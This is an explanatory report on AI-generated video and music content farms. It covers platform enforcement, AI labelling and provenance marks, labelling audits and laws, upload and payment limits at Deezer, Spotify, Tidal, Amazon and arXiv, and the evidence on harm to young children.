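A copyright case from October 2026 shows a farm benefiting from automatic enforcement. Media Nov Records fills YouTube with AI-generated loops and also sells a tool that files copyright claims. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that the company claimed to own musician Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed the video, gave her channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals. When the news site 404 Media emailed Media Nov, the company dropped the claim within minutes. It said it did so because the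 video had no views, but the video had 125,000. Google leaves copyright removals out of YouTube's enforcement report, so cases like this don't appear in the appeal figures above.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge platforms' decisions. Platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them directly, according to the European Commission. Users can also turn to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which covers YouTube and accepts disputes about suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre received more than 24,000 complaints about all platforms in the year to March 2026, Courthouse News reported.

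In October 2025 the centre complained that YouTube's lack of cooperation was denying users meaningful access to this remedy. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia. The dispute matters especially for clusters, because an outsider can judge whether a video broke a rule by watching it, but only the platform has the evidence that two accounts share a device or a script. Publishing that evidence would teach farms what to hide, so a confidential review by an outside body is one of the few ways to check it.

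Even a successful appeal may come too late. Fortune (2017) described a creator named Taylor, with more than 750,000 followers, whose videos YouTube kept marking as unsuitable for advertisers. He won every appeal but one, but many videos get most of their views in the first day or two. By the time he won, he had already lost the ad money, and he took a job driving a dump truck.

YouTube began testing a less abrupt procedure in October 2026. *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that some channels facing termination for spam now enter a 30-day locked period instead, during which the owner can't upload or comment. The owner can appeal, remove the offending videos or delete every video on the channel. Owners who delete everything can keep their subscribers, channel name and place in the payment program, according to *Your favorite YouTube channel could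 suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026).

The warning should help honest creators, who can make their case before losing the channel. The option to delete everything mostly helps farms. An animator who took it would lose years of work, while Button Rhymes could replace a thousand songs for about $5,500 and keep its account, which is harder to replace. YouTube could fix this by making emptied channels qualify for payment from scratch.

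## Do labels and viewer filters reduce the problem?

Labelling a video requires a much simpler judgment than closing a channel, for which a platform has to decide that the channel is a farm. Somebody states a fact about the video, such as whether AI generated it, and viewers can then avoid it or filter it out. Whether this hurts farms depends on how many of their videos are labelled correctly and what happens to those videos afterward. YouTube has used a similar system for nearly seven years.

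### The made-for-kids declaration

Since January 2020, after its settlement over children's data, YouTube has required creators to declare whether their videos are made for kids. Videos declared made for kids can earn less, so creators have a reason to answer "no". YouTube's shopping affiliate programme also excludes channels that carry the label, according to PPC Land's *Made for kids*.

Creators can also easily choose the wrong audience setting by mistake. There is no option for a mixed audience, and YouTube's analytics aren't designed to show whether children are watching, according to YouTube's *Frequently asked questions about “made for kids”*. YouTube's *Set your channel or video’s audience* says the company uses machine learning to find videos clearly directed at young children. It may override a wrong setting and act against the account. YouTube doesn't appear to have published how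 many settings it overrides, so outsiders don't know how often creators choose the wrong one.

The closest outside evidence is a study by Gkolemi and colleagues. Channels with disturbing videos rarely carried the "made for kids" label, but most individual videos did, including the disturbing ones, possibly because their operators wanted YouTube to recommend them to children. Many of these labels were presumably accurate, since the operators did want children to watch, but the label describes a video's audience and is not evidence that the video is suitable for children.

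The best-documented wrong audience labels came from Disney. The company set the audience for whole channels, so children's videos uploaded to a channel marked "not made for kids" got the wrong label by default. In mid-2020 YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos with material from *Frozen*, *Toy Story* and other films. Disney kept its policy of labeling by channel, according to the FTC's description of the complaint. The wrong labels allowed YouTube to collect data on the children watching, show them targeted ads and automatically play videos meant for older viewers afterwards.

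The FTC reported that Disney agreed in September 2025 to pay $10 million and that a federal judge later finalised the order. Disney must also review whether its videos need the label, unless YouTube starts determining its users' ages or stops letting creators choose the label. Tubefilter's *Disney fined $10 million for failing to label YouTube videos* compared the outcome with YouTube's own settlement, which also went beyond a fine.

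The case shows that an uploader can be liable for a wrong label. But the settlement came five years after YouTube's warning, and the uploader was one of the best-known companies in the United States. Regulators would find it much harder to collect a penalty from an anonymous operator abroad.

### What YouTube wants creators to disclose about AI

Since 2024, YouTube has asked creators to disclose some uses of AI. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* covers videos that make a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alter footage of a real event or place, or show a realistic scene that never happened. It also covers AI-generated music when music is the video's main focus. Creators don't have to disclose AI used in animation, obvious fantasy, scripts, thumbnails or captions.

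The rule treats typical farm videos very differently.

| Farm video | Must the operator disclose AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tornado approaching a real city | Yes | The scene looks real but never happened |
| Cartoon bus with an AI-generated song | Yes | The music is the main focus |
| Cartoon kitten in a pool of slime, with spoken dialogue | No | Animation is exempt |
| Real photographs with an AI-written script in the operator's cloned voice | No | YouTube exempts scripts and clones of one's own voice |

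Under the rule, Button Rhymes would have to disclose its generated songs but not its generated pictures. If it switched from songs to stories, it could stop disclosing altogether. The rule makes sense if its purpose is to keep viewers from mistaking fabricated scenes for real ones, but it isn't designed to identify mass production.

In May 2026 YouTube made the labels easier to see. They now appear directly below long videos and on top of Shorts, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). For animated or unrealistic videos, viewers still have to open the full description to see the label.

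YouTube also began adding labels itself when a creator hasn't declared any AI use but YouTube's software detects significant photorealistic AI. A creator who disagrees can usually remove the label by answering "no". Labels are permanent on videos made with YouTube's own AI tools, on videos whose metadata identifies them as fully AI-generated, and on videos that a YouTube employee has reviewed. A dishonest operator can therefore remove a correct label if the only evidence is YouTube's detection software. Operators who do this consistently risk losing their videos or their place in the Partner Program. YouTube doesn't appear to have published how often it imposes these penalties.

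### How C2PA and SynthID work, and where they fail

Automatic labels depend partly on provenance data, which generating tools attach to a file or hide inside it. The main standard for attached data comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A tool that follows it adds a signed record to each file. When someone uploads the file, the platform's software can read the record and add a label.

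This can fail at each step. The tool may not add a record. In March 2026 Meta didn't seem to be adding C2PA data to images and videos from its own AI site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. It instead used metadata from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news organisations. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

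Editing can also remove the record. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) calls the loss of labels during editing or re-uploading a common problem for the industry. An operator who joins 28 generated clips into a song and exports the result may lose the record without trying to hide anything. Some platforms read the record but use it only internally, according to Andy Parsons of the software company Adobe, one of the people behind the standard. He was speaking to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception.

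Google's SynthID is a watermark in the image, video or sound itself, so it can survive when the metadata disappears. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *Briefing*, tried ten slightly edited screenshots of images from Google's Gemini, and Gemini recognised all ten. After a student heavily cropped an image and randomly distorted its pixels, Gemini no longer recognised it. These tests were small and covered only images. SynthID identifies only material from tools that embed it, which at the time were Google's.

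In late 2025, TikTok began adding its own invisible watermark to videos made with its tools and to uploads that carry C2PA data. Only TikTok can read the watermark, which makes it harder for others to remove but means YouTube can't use it to identify videos reposted there. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

Operators can also choose a generator that adds no watermark, so watermarks mostly catch operators who use mainstream tools and don't hide their use of AI. Many farms probably fit that description, since most viewers don't seem to penalise them for using AI.

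### How many AI videos get a label

Three audits have measured how often platforms label AI content. Stanusch and colleagues looked at posts already on the platforms, while Indicator created images and videos with AI tools and posted them.

| Audit | Sample | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI content in top search results for 13 hashtags in three countries | About half on TikTok; 23% of 13 posts on Instagram |
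| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 33% overall; 55% on Pinterest, the best result |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on the same five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest; about 50% on YouTube; about a third on TikTok; 14% on Instagram |

In the October audit, Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform had improved by March except Instagram, which labelled 15 of 105 images. YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, and its failures were concentrated on particular tools.

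These results probably overstate how well the systems would work against a determined farm. The March test used material from three large companies that have promised to mark their output, yet half of it went unlabelled on YouTube. A farm using an unmarked tool would be harder to catch. But real operators sometimes disclose AI use voluntarily, which may be why TikTok did better in Stanusch and colleagues' study of ordinary posts than in Indicator's tests.

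A label can also be hard to find. In June 2025 TikTok accepted a hashtag as disclosure, even one at the end of a long list that viewers had to expand, and Instagram's desktop website showed no official labels. Stanusch and colleagues judged more than 80 percent of the AI content they found to be photorealistic, so most of it could have misled someone who missed the label.

Both Indicator audits used only AI material, so they measured the share of it that platforms labelled, but not how often platforms put AI labels on handmade videos. Such mistakes matter little while a label has no consequences, but they would matter a great deal if platforms hid labelled videos or stopped paying for them.

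### What happens to a labelled video

YouTube's AI labels "do not affect how our videos are recommended or whether they can earn money", Rene Ritchie, the company's liaison to creators, said, according to Quartz (2026). The made-for-kids declaration, by contrast, immediately reduces what a video can earn. Because the AI label doesn't directly reduce earnings, creators have less reason to hide their use of AI, but content farms also lose nothing by disclosing it.

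On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without a label. Creators can restore a post's reach by adding the label or winning an appeal, according to *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026). Labelled posts keep their reach, and cartoons are exempt. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer be recommended to new people, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

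The rule's effect will depend on how many undisclosed posts Meta detects. If Meta still catches one in seven, the share that Instagram labelled in March, an operator who never discloses would lose recommendations on a seventh of their posts. Hiding AI use would be worthwhile only if a label drove away more than a seventh of viewers, or if the penalty for repeat offenders were weak. Many operators will probably add the label, which would increase disclosure on Instagram without reducing the amount of slop. Harrison Dupré notes that the rule doesn't affect the AI-animated dramas about cruel fruit that were popular at the time.

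No large platform appears to have published an experiment on whether labels change what people watch. Comparing the views of labelled and unlabelled videos doesn't answer the question, because the two groups also differ in subject, quality and the honesty of their creators. A platform could easily test this by showing the label on a video to a random half of its viewers and comparing how long each half watched. Without such a test, it is unclear whether labels reduce slop's audience.

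### Filters on Pinterest and TikTok, and none on YouTube

Filters let viewers use labels to choose what the recommender system shows. Pinterest has gone furthest among the large platforms. In April 2025 it announced AI labels for images and an option to see fewer such posts (*Introducing Gen AI Labels*, 2025). In October it added a setting that lets users turn down AI content in chosen categories, such as home décor. Users can reverse their choices at any time, according to PPC Land's *Pinterest introduces new controls for AI generated content in feeds* (2025). Social Media Today noted that the setting works only on images that Pinterest's software has identified as AI-generated.

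In November 2025 TikTok said it would test a control that lets viewers see more or less AI content, alongside its existing controls for subjects such as dance and sports. Viewers can't use it to remove AI content entirely. A year later TikTok announced further AI transparency measures and parental controls, according to *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026).

As of November 2026, YouTube had no viewer filter for AI-generated video. Oisin's *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (2026) explains that viewers can't filter by the site's AI labels, and suggests switching off Shorts, paying for a subscription to avoid AI-made advertisements, or installing another company's browser extension. YouTube is developing a filter for AI-generated songs on its music service, according to ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music,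 With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026). Egbon's *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* (2026) reports that some sites offer filters, while on others avoiding AI content takes dedicated effort.

Viewers without a filter can tell a platform that they aren't interested in a video, but Li and Banks cite research suggesting this often seems ineffective. Viewers also have to do it one video at a time, after each video has appeared.

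Silverman and Mantzarlis argue that if enough people opt out, filters could reduce the audience for slop and with it the incentive to make any. They also concede that only the most savvy users will find settings hidden in menus. The arithmetic suggests that an optional filter would barely affect farms:

share of views lost = share of viewers using the filter × share of the farm's videos with a label

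If 10 percent of viewers used a filter and the platform labelled half of a farm's videos, the farm would lose 5 percent of its views. For the farm with 1,000 generated songs in the earlier example, profit would fall from $14,200 to $13,200. If the platform turned the filter on for everybody, the farm would lose half its views and still make a profit of $4,200. These figures assume that the farm doesn't respond by removing the marks, which it would have good reason to do if labels halved its views.

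A filter can still be worth having, because a viewer who hates AI videos and sees half as many of them is better off regardless of how the filter affects the farm.

### Labelling law in December 2026

Voluntary labelling has disappointed some of the people who promoted it. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that its March results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Several governments have since made some form of labelling compulsory.

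| Place | Start date | Main duties | Does the law cover cartoons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | September 1, 2025 | AI services add visible labels and metadata; platforms check uploads and label them | Yes |
| European Union (AI Act, Article 50) | August 2, 2026 | Providers of generators mark output so that software can detect it; professional users disclose deepfakes | Hidden mark only |
| California (AI Transparency Act) | August 2, 2026 | Large providers add hidden marks and offer a free detector | Hidden mark; visible label optional |

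China's rules place the heaviest duties on platforms. A platform must label a video as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform's software finds traces of AI. The rules haven't kept AI cartoons off Chinese apps. TMTPost reported on AI-made children's videos there in August 2026, almost a year after the rules took effect.

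European Union negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give generators already on the market until December 2 to add the marks. Stanusch and colleagues explain that Article 50 doesn't bind platforms that only distribute AI content. Those platforms fall under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on realistic synthetic media among the possible measures. The generator therefore has to put a hidden mark in a farm's cartoons, but nobody has to show viewers a label.

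California legislators postponed the start date of the state's law. From January 1, 2027, large platforms there must also detect provenance data and let users see it. Both of Indicator's audits took place before the European and Californian duties began, so they can't show whether either law has improved labelling.

The laws should make hidden marks more common, which would help platforms identify videos from mainstream tools. None of the laws limits how many videos an operator may publish or how much a platform may pay for them.

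### Why a label does little for a two-year-old

An adult who sees an AI label on footage of a destroyed port can look for a second source. A two-year-old can't read the label, understand what AI-generated means or decide what to watch next, and often the next video starts automatically. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argued in an April 2026 letter to YouTube with more than 200 signatories that many young viewers can't read or understand a disclosure, which leaves their parents to chase individual videos, The Republic reported.

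A parent in the next room won't see the label on a cartoon. If there is one, it's in the expanded description, which somebody has to open while the video is playing. Finding it wouldn't help much, because parents already know that a cartoon isn't real. They need to know whether it makes sense and whether it teaches a child something dangerous, such as that people who cross the road turn into balloons. A cartoon can pass or fail on both counts whether it was handmade or AI-generated.

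The made-for-kids declaration affects small children more because YouTube's software acts on it and nobody has to read it. An AI label could work the same way if parents had a switch that removed labelled videos from a child's account. Fairplay asked for a switch that would block such videos even when the child searched for them, and for stricter limits on AI content for children.

YouTube told The Republic that it already restricts AI-generated content in YouTube Kids to a small set of high-quality channels, that parents can block channels, and that it was developing labels for the app. *AI content to be automatically labeled on YouTube* (2026) reports that the automatic labels introduced on the main site the following month didn't extend to YouTube Kids. A parental switch would also need reliable labels on cartoons, but YouTube's disclosure rule mostly exempts cartoons.

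## What have limits on uploads and payments achieved in music, books and research papers?

A content farm whose videos are labeled as AI-made can still upload as many as it likes and earn the same for each view. Some distributors of songs, books and research papers have gone further than labels by capping uploads or by refusing to promote or pay for AI-made work. They acted first because generated text and music became cheap before generated video did. Video platforms have hardly used these measures.

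### Deezer stops recommending AI songs

Most musicians, and most music farms, send their songs to a distributor, a company that delivers each track to many streaming services at once. In January 2025 the French service Deezer began scanning these deliveries for the traces that music generators leave in the sound, which people usually can't hear. Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists, but the tracks stay in the catalogue, where anyone can search for them.

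The figures below come from Deezer (2025) and from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is the remainder that each percentage implies.

| Month | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of deliveries | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | about 90,000 |
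| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | about 77,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | unclear |

Deezer's refusal to recommend AI songs didn't discourage farms from sending them. Deliveries of AI songs rose ninefold in a year and a half, while deliveries of other music held roughly steady. A distributor sends a farm's song to Deezer along with other streaming services, and the farm saves nothing by leaving Deezer out.

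Few people play these songs. Fully AI tracks get between 1 and 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and Deezer judged up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, probably played by bots to collect royalties. A background note in the April release gives 70 percent. With either figure, people playing AI songs made up less than 1 percent of all streams. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it judges fraudulent.

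Despite the 85 percent figure, AI songs accounted for a minority of streaming fraud on Deezer in 2025. Deezer judged 8 percent of all its streams that year to be fraudulent, and fraudulent plays of AI songs were only about 1 to 2.5 percent of all streams, so at least two-thirds of the fraud used other tracks.

Deezer credits its exclusion rule for the low listening to AI songs. That is plausible, since Deezer found that 97 percent of people in a blind test couldn't tell AI songs from a real one, so listeners probably aren't avoiding them because of how they sound. But Deezer has published no figures from before the rule, and new songs by unknown acts get few plays anyway.

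Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI track in their playlists. A single track was enough to be counted, and some of the 57 percent were counted because of the detector's mistakes. Deezer says it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks, but at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a library of 1,000 such tracks would have almost a 10 percent chance of containing a false alarm. Still, most of the 57 percent had probably saved an AI song, so AI music does find human listeners where services recommend it.

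Deezer's detector covers only fully AI-generated music. If a farm pays someone to sing over a generated backing track, the song counts as "AI-assisted", and Deezer doesn't usually tag it. In July 2026 Deezer added a rule to delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months. A farm could use a few bot plays to avoid the six-month rule, but it would then risk having the track deleted for fraud.

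### Paying less, or not at all

Streaming services have a strong reason to care about fake listening. Spotify, Apple Music and several others use what Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) calls a pro rata model, in which an artist's pay depends on their share of all plays:

royalties = royalty pool × artist's streams ÷ all streams

If a farm's bots add 2 percent to total plays, everyone else's pay falls by about 2 percent. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty to a scheme in which bots played hundreds of thousands of AI songs billions of times. The scheme earned more than $8 million in royalties.

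Since 2024, Spotify has required a track to reach 1,000 streams within twelve months before it earns anything. When it announced the rule, Spotify said that tens of millions of tracks fell short and that they had been earning an average of 3 cents a month each. It also requires a minimum number of different listeners, which it keeps secret.

The rule hurts farms that spread their plays across many songs to avoid notice. Suppose a stream pays 0.3 cents and a farm's bots play 100,000 songs 500 times each. The farm would have made $150,000 before the rule and would make nothing now. But it would make $150,000 again if its bots played 50,000 songs 1,000 times each. The North Carolina scheme would probably have cleared the minimum easily, since two billion plays of 200,000 songs, for instance, would average 10,000 plays a song.

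Spotify doesn't appear to have published how the minimum affected uploads, but spam kept arriving. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, writes that Spotify has kept more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations and removed another 75 million AI tracks. The 75 million probably include all kinds of spam, since Venable describes a platform removing more than 75 million "spam tracks" in 12 months. Creative Bloq reported that Spotify decided in August 2026 to stop recommending artists it labels as AI personas.

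Tidal, a smaller service, went further and found that withholding pay didn't work. Earlier in 2026 it had begun tagging fully AI tracks and paying no royalties on them. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that such tracks still made up 43 percent of deliveries over 90 days, and more than 60 percent on November 6. The catalogue held about 27 million of them, of which 94 percent came from one generator, Suno, and 96 percent had had no plays in three months. As with Deezer, one small service's refusal to pay gives a farm little reason to stop when the distributor delivers to every service.

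Tidal will therefore start deleting these tracks on December 9 and has barred distributors from delivering more. It expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day. The company that supplies its detector claims a false positive rate below 0.02 percent. Houghton's figures imply a catalogue of about 430 million tracks, so Tidal could wrongly delete up to 80,000 human-made ones even at that rate. Farms can still send AI-assisted tracks, and Tidal won't act against songs that AI composed and people recorded.

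### YouTube splits its music payments

On December 4, 2026, YouTube stopped paying a share of its music and Premium subscription income for fully AI-generated songs. These songs can still earn advertising income. *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that record industry executives had lobbied for the change for months. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, said cheap AI songs were taking money from human artists, but that the financial effect so far was not significant. He wouldn't say how much AI music YouTube has.

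The change is too recent for its effect to have been measured. YouTube identifies the songs using its own software, uploaders' disclosures and digital watermarks, so a farm that discloses nothing and uses a generator that adds no watermark only has to evade the software. Musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song still get paid, which leaves the same loophole as at Deezer and Tidal.

In October 2026 YouTube Music began labelling songs "primarily" made with generative AI, and McNeal (2026), in *Hate AI songs?*, says the labels will extend to the main YouTube app. The labels cover more songs than the payment rule, so a labelled song can still earn subscription money. YouTube says it is also cutting back on recommending low-quality AI music, but gives no figures.

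### Caps on books and papers

Amazon has limited self-publishers since September 2023, when it capped them at three new titles a day as machine-written books spread through its shop. Amazon said that it hadn't seen a surge in publishing and that the cap would affect very few people, who could ask for an exception. It doesn't appear to have published any results of the cap.

Amazon's cap of three titles a day still allows more than a thousand a year, which is more than any human author needs and gives a farm plenty of chances at a hit. Amazon also allows each person only one account, so a farm that wants to publish more must find other people to lend their names, tax details and bank accounts. The one-account rule is probably a bigger obstacle than the cap.

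arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before journals review them, chose a much tighter limit. From October 1, 2026, each submitter could post two papers a month. arXiv called this a stopgap response to AI and said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions nevertheless rose from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, Times Higher Education reported.

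October also tends to be busier than September, so one month can't show whether submissions would have risen faster without the cap. At two papers each, it would take at least 21,000 submitters to post 42,152 papers, so most of the growth must come from many people posting one or two papers, whom the cap doesn't affect. A prolific group can also avoid the cap by having its co-authors take turns submitting. The cap may still spare moderators the worst individual cases, which would be a reasonable aim for a stopgap.

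### What would work for video?

Creative Bloq argues that music services act against slop because subscribers' money goes into a shared pool, whereas YouTube depends mainly on advertising. YouTube's December decision fits this argument, because it treats the same song differently depending on where the money comes from. But slop still harms other creators on an ad-funded service, since a viewer who spends ten minutes on a generated video isn't watching theirs. Musicians also have record companies to lobby for them, and most video creators have no equivalent.

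YouTube Shorts are more like music than Creative Bloq suggests. YouTube pools the advertising money from the Shorts feed and divides it among channels according to their views, so a farm's clips reduce what other channels earn unless they bring in extra advertising. A rule that kept mass-produced clips out of that pool would follow the same logic as the music decision. It would have little effect on Button Rhymes, which earns its money from advertisements on long videos.

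A minimum number of views per video would do even less. Under the earlier assumptions, a farm's 499 failed songs get 100 views each and its one hit gets 10 million. At $1 per thousand views, a 1,000-view minimum would cost the farm $50 out of about $10,050. Reaching the minimum would also be much weaker evidence of demand on a feed, where a clip can collect 1,000 views from people who never chose it, than in a catalogue, where listeners more often pick a song. YouTube's requirements for channels, such as the 2018 entry bar, at least count a channel's videos together.

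Deezer's exclusion rule looks more promising, because video farms depend on recommendations to reach human viewers, while many music farms use bots. A nursery rhyme channel that YouTube never recommended would lose most of its audience. But such a rule would also hide good AI videos, and farms that hire actors would escape it. Errors would be a bigger problem on YouTube too. With Deezer's claimed false positive rate, a detector that checked all 20 million daily uploads could wrongly flag up to 2,000 handmade videos a day, compared with fewer than ten tracks a day at Deezer. Video detectors may well be less accurate.

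How well an upload cap works depends on how hard it is to open another account. YouTube already limits each channel's daily uploads but doesn't publish the number, and Jo Jo Funland's 50 videos a day suggest that the limit is generous. If YouTube adopted Amazon's cap of three a day, a farm that posts ten videos a day would need four channels instead of one. At $300 each, the three extra channels would cost $900, a small part of the $10,000 that a single hit might earn. At $3,000 each, they would cost $9,000, most of that money. A news broadcaster that posts dozens of clips a day would need an exemption, and reviewers would have to decide who else deserves one.

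YouTube could also count uploads by payee, since one payment account can serve many channels. A farm's twenty channels would then share one allowance, unless the farm found twenty people to collect the money or a network to collect it for them. Unlike a cap on each channel, this would tie the farm's size to the number of payees it could recruit, and recruiting them is much harder to automate than making videos.

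## What harm can mass-generated video do to young children, and which protections suit them?

A cap on uploads or payments would reduce the number of content-farm videos, but it wouldn't make the remaining ones suitable for a two-year-old. Small children can't judge whether a video is suitable, and parents rarely watch every video with them. How much protection children need depends on how often they see mass-generated videos and how the videos affect them, and researchers know little about either.

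### The New York Times test

In February 2026, The New York Times published the best-known attempt to find out how much AI-made video YouTube recommends to young children. Its journalists played videos from popular channels such as CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel in a private browser window, then spent 15 minutes at a time scrolling through the Shorts YouTube recommended. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos this way, at different times of day over several weeks. To identify AI-made videos, they looked for YouTube's AI labels and for visual errors, and used AI-detection software as a further check.

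In one session, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40 percent of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated images. The newspaper gave no percentage for its other sessions, so this is not an average and may be the highest figure it found. The sample was also small. If each clip lasted 30 seconds, the journalists saw about 30 clips, a dozen of them apparently AI-made. The children's advocacy group Fairplay soon repeated the figure without these caveats in a press release, *YouTube* (2026), which said that 40 percent of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI-generated content.

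The journalists used a private window with no viewing history, and they focused on Shorts because most AI tools produce short clips. Their test is therefore closest to what a child would see after picking up a phone and starting to scroll. Allison Sims, a mother in Texas, told the newspaper that she often put on YouTube for her two-year-old while she made dinner, and the girl soon worked out how to scroll through Shorts. Sims removed the app from the iPad after finding disturbing clips in the history.

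The AI-made clips were mostly strange. In a version of "Old MacDonald", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. In an alphabet video, a pink elephant and an orange flamingo perform gymnastics on tightropes. Many clips contained garbled text, and none ran much longer than 30 seconds. One of the few creators the journalists could identify, Syeda Jaria Hassan of Sargodha, Pakistan, is a former Montessori teacher who now makes such videos full time. When criticized for her effects, she pointed out that children's television relies on them too.

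The newspaper sent YouTube five channels as examples. YouTube suspended all five from the Partner Program, which also kept them out of YouTube Kids. It took three realistic AI videos off the app and deleted another video in which animals change colour after an injection, but similar clips stayed up on the same channel. Gioino (2026) reported in *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids* that Rachel Franz of Fairplay objected that the company shouldn't depend on outsiders to find examples. She argued that YouTube's mass removals during the 2017 Elsagate scandal showed it could find such videos at scale, but that it now seemed to act only on channels that got press coverage.

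### How strong is the evidence for each harm?

Critics propose four main harms, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Proposed harm | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Mental overload | Experiments with fantastical cartoons made without AI | Moderate for an effect lasting minutes; none for a lasting one |
| Confusing fantasy with reality | Expert judgment, plus studies of adults | Weak |
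| False lessons | Documented errors in the videos | Strong that errors exist; none on whether children learn them |
| Displacing better programmes and play | Research linking programme quality to language skills | Moderate that quality matters; none on the effect of AI videos |

No published experiment appears to have measured how watching AI-made videos from a feed affects young children. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that there are few studies of how even short-form video in general affects young children.

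The research on overload is the most developed. In an early experiment, Lillard and Peterson had 60 four-year-olds watch nine minutes of a fast or slow cartoon, or draw instead. Those who saw the fast cartoon did worse afterwards on tests of self-control and related skills. But the fast cartoon also had more impossible events, and when Lillard and others separated speed from fantasy, only fantasy made a difference. *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention* (Arian Namazi and Sadeghi, 2024) reviewed 15 experiments with 1,855 children aged two to seven. The results for speed conflicted, while fantasy tended to weaken children's ability to suppress an automatic response. Only seven of the experiments tested the children before they watched anything.

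Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons*, ran a more careful test with 36 toddlers aged 18 months. They made pairs of clips from old Looney Tunes cartoons, one with an impossible event, such as Daffy Duck multiplying himself to perform a dance, and one without. The paired clips had the same length and characters and did not differ significantly in cuts or flicker. Each toddler watched about seven minutes of one kind, and the other kind about a week later.

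Between viewings, a distraction appeared on one side of the screen, followed by a reward on the other. Toddlers gradually learn to ignore the distraction and look ahead to where the reward will be, but they did so less often after watching the impossible events. They turned to the distraction no faster, and their gaze patterns were the same during both kinds of cartoon. Essex and colleagues suggest that the toddlers had used up mental effort trying to make sense of what they saw.

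An AI-made clip of a horse hatching from an egg would probably have a similar effect, since that event is also impossible. But Daffy Duck had the same effect, so this is a poor argument against AI in particular. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts beyond the session or builds up over months of viewing. All but one of the 36 toddlers came from families with university degrees, so the results may not apply to every child.

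Worries that children will confuse fantasy with reality rest mostly on expert judgment. AI can put a realistic giraffe on a realistic diving board, which a hand-drawn cartoon can't, and Barr thinks small children would struggle to tell what is real. McCall Booth, another Georgetown psychologist, thinks children who get used to such scenes may find fakes harder to spot later. Essex and colleagues note that at about 18 months toddlers begin to notice when a scene breaks the rules but can't yet use the story to explain why. Older children can accept that a cartoon sponge changes shape because he is a sponge.

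Fairplay's letter to YouTube also cites research finding that adults correctly identify AI-generated material only about half the time and become more likely to mistake it for real after seeing a lot of it. These findings are relevant to parents who have to vet the videos, but the research didn't test children.

False lessons, such as a garbled alphabet, are easy to document, but how much children absorb from them is harder to establish. Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026) note in *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* that two-year-olds have limited ability to apply what they see on a screen to real life. This makes good videos less useful to them and presumably makes bad ones less harmful. Children of four or five can apply more, so a wrong lesson about crossing the road probably matters more for them.

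The closest tests of AI material used videos or stories designed to teach. *Enjoyment of AI-generated stories blending art and science* (2025) is about AI-generated stories meant to encourage preschoolers to care for the environment. In Media & Learning's *When AI took over my teaching videos, students enjoyed them less*, a teacher reports that adults learned as much from AI-made lessons as from human-made ones but enjoyed them less. Neither involves material like a content farm's clips, which only need to keep a child watching.

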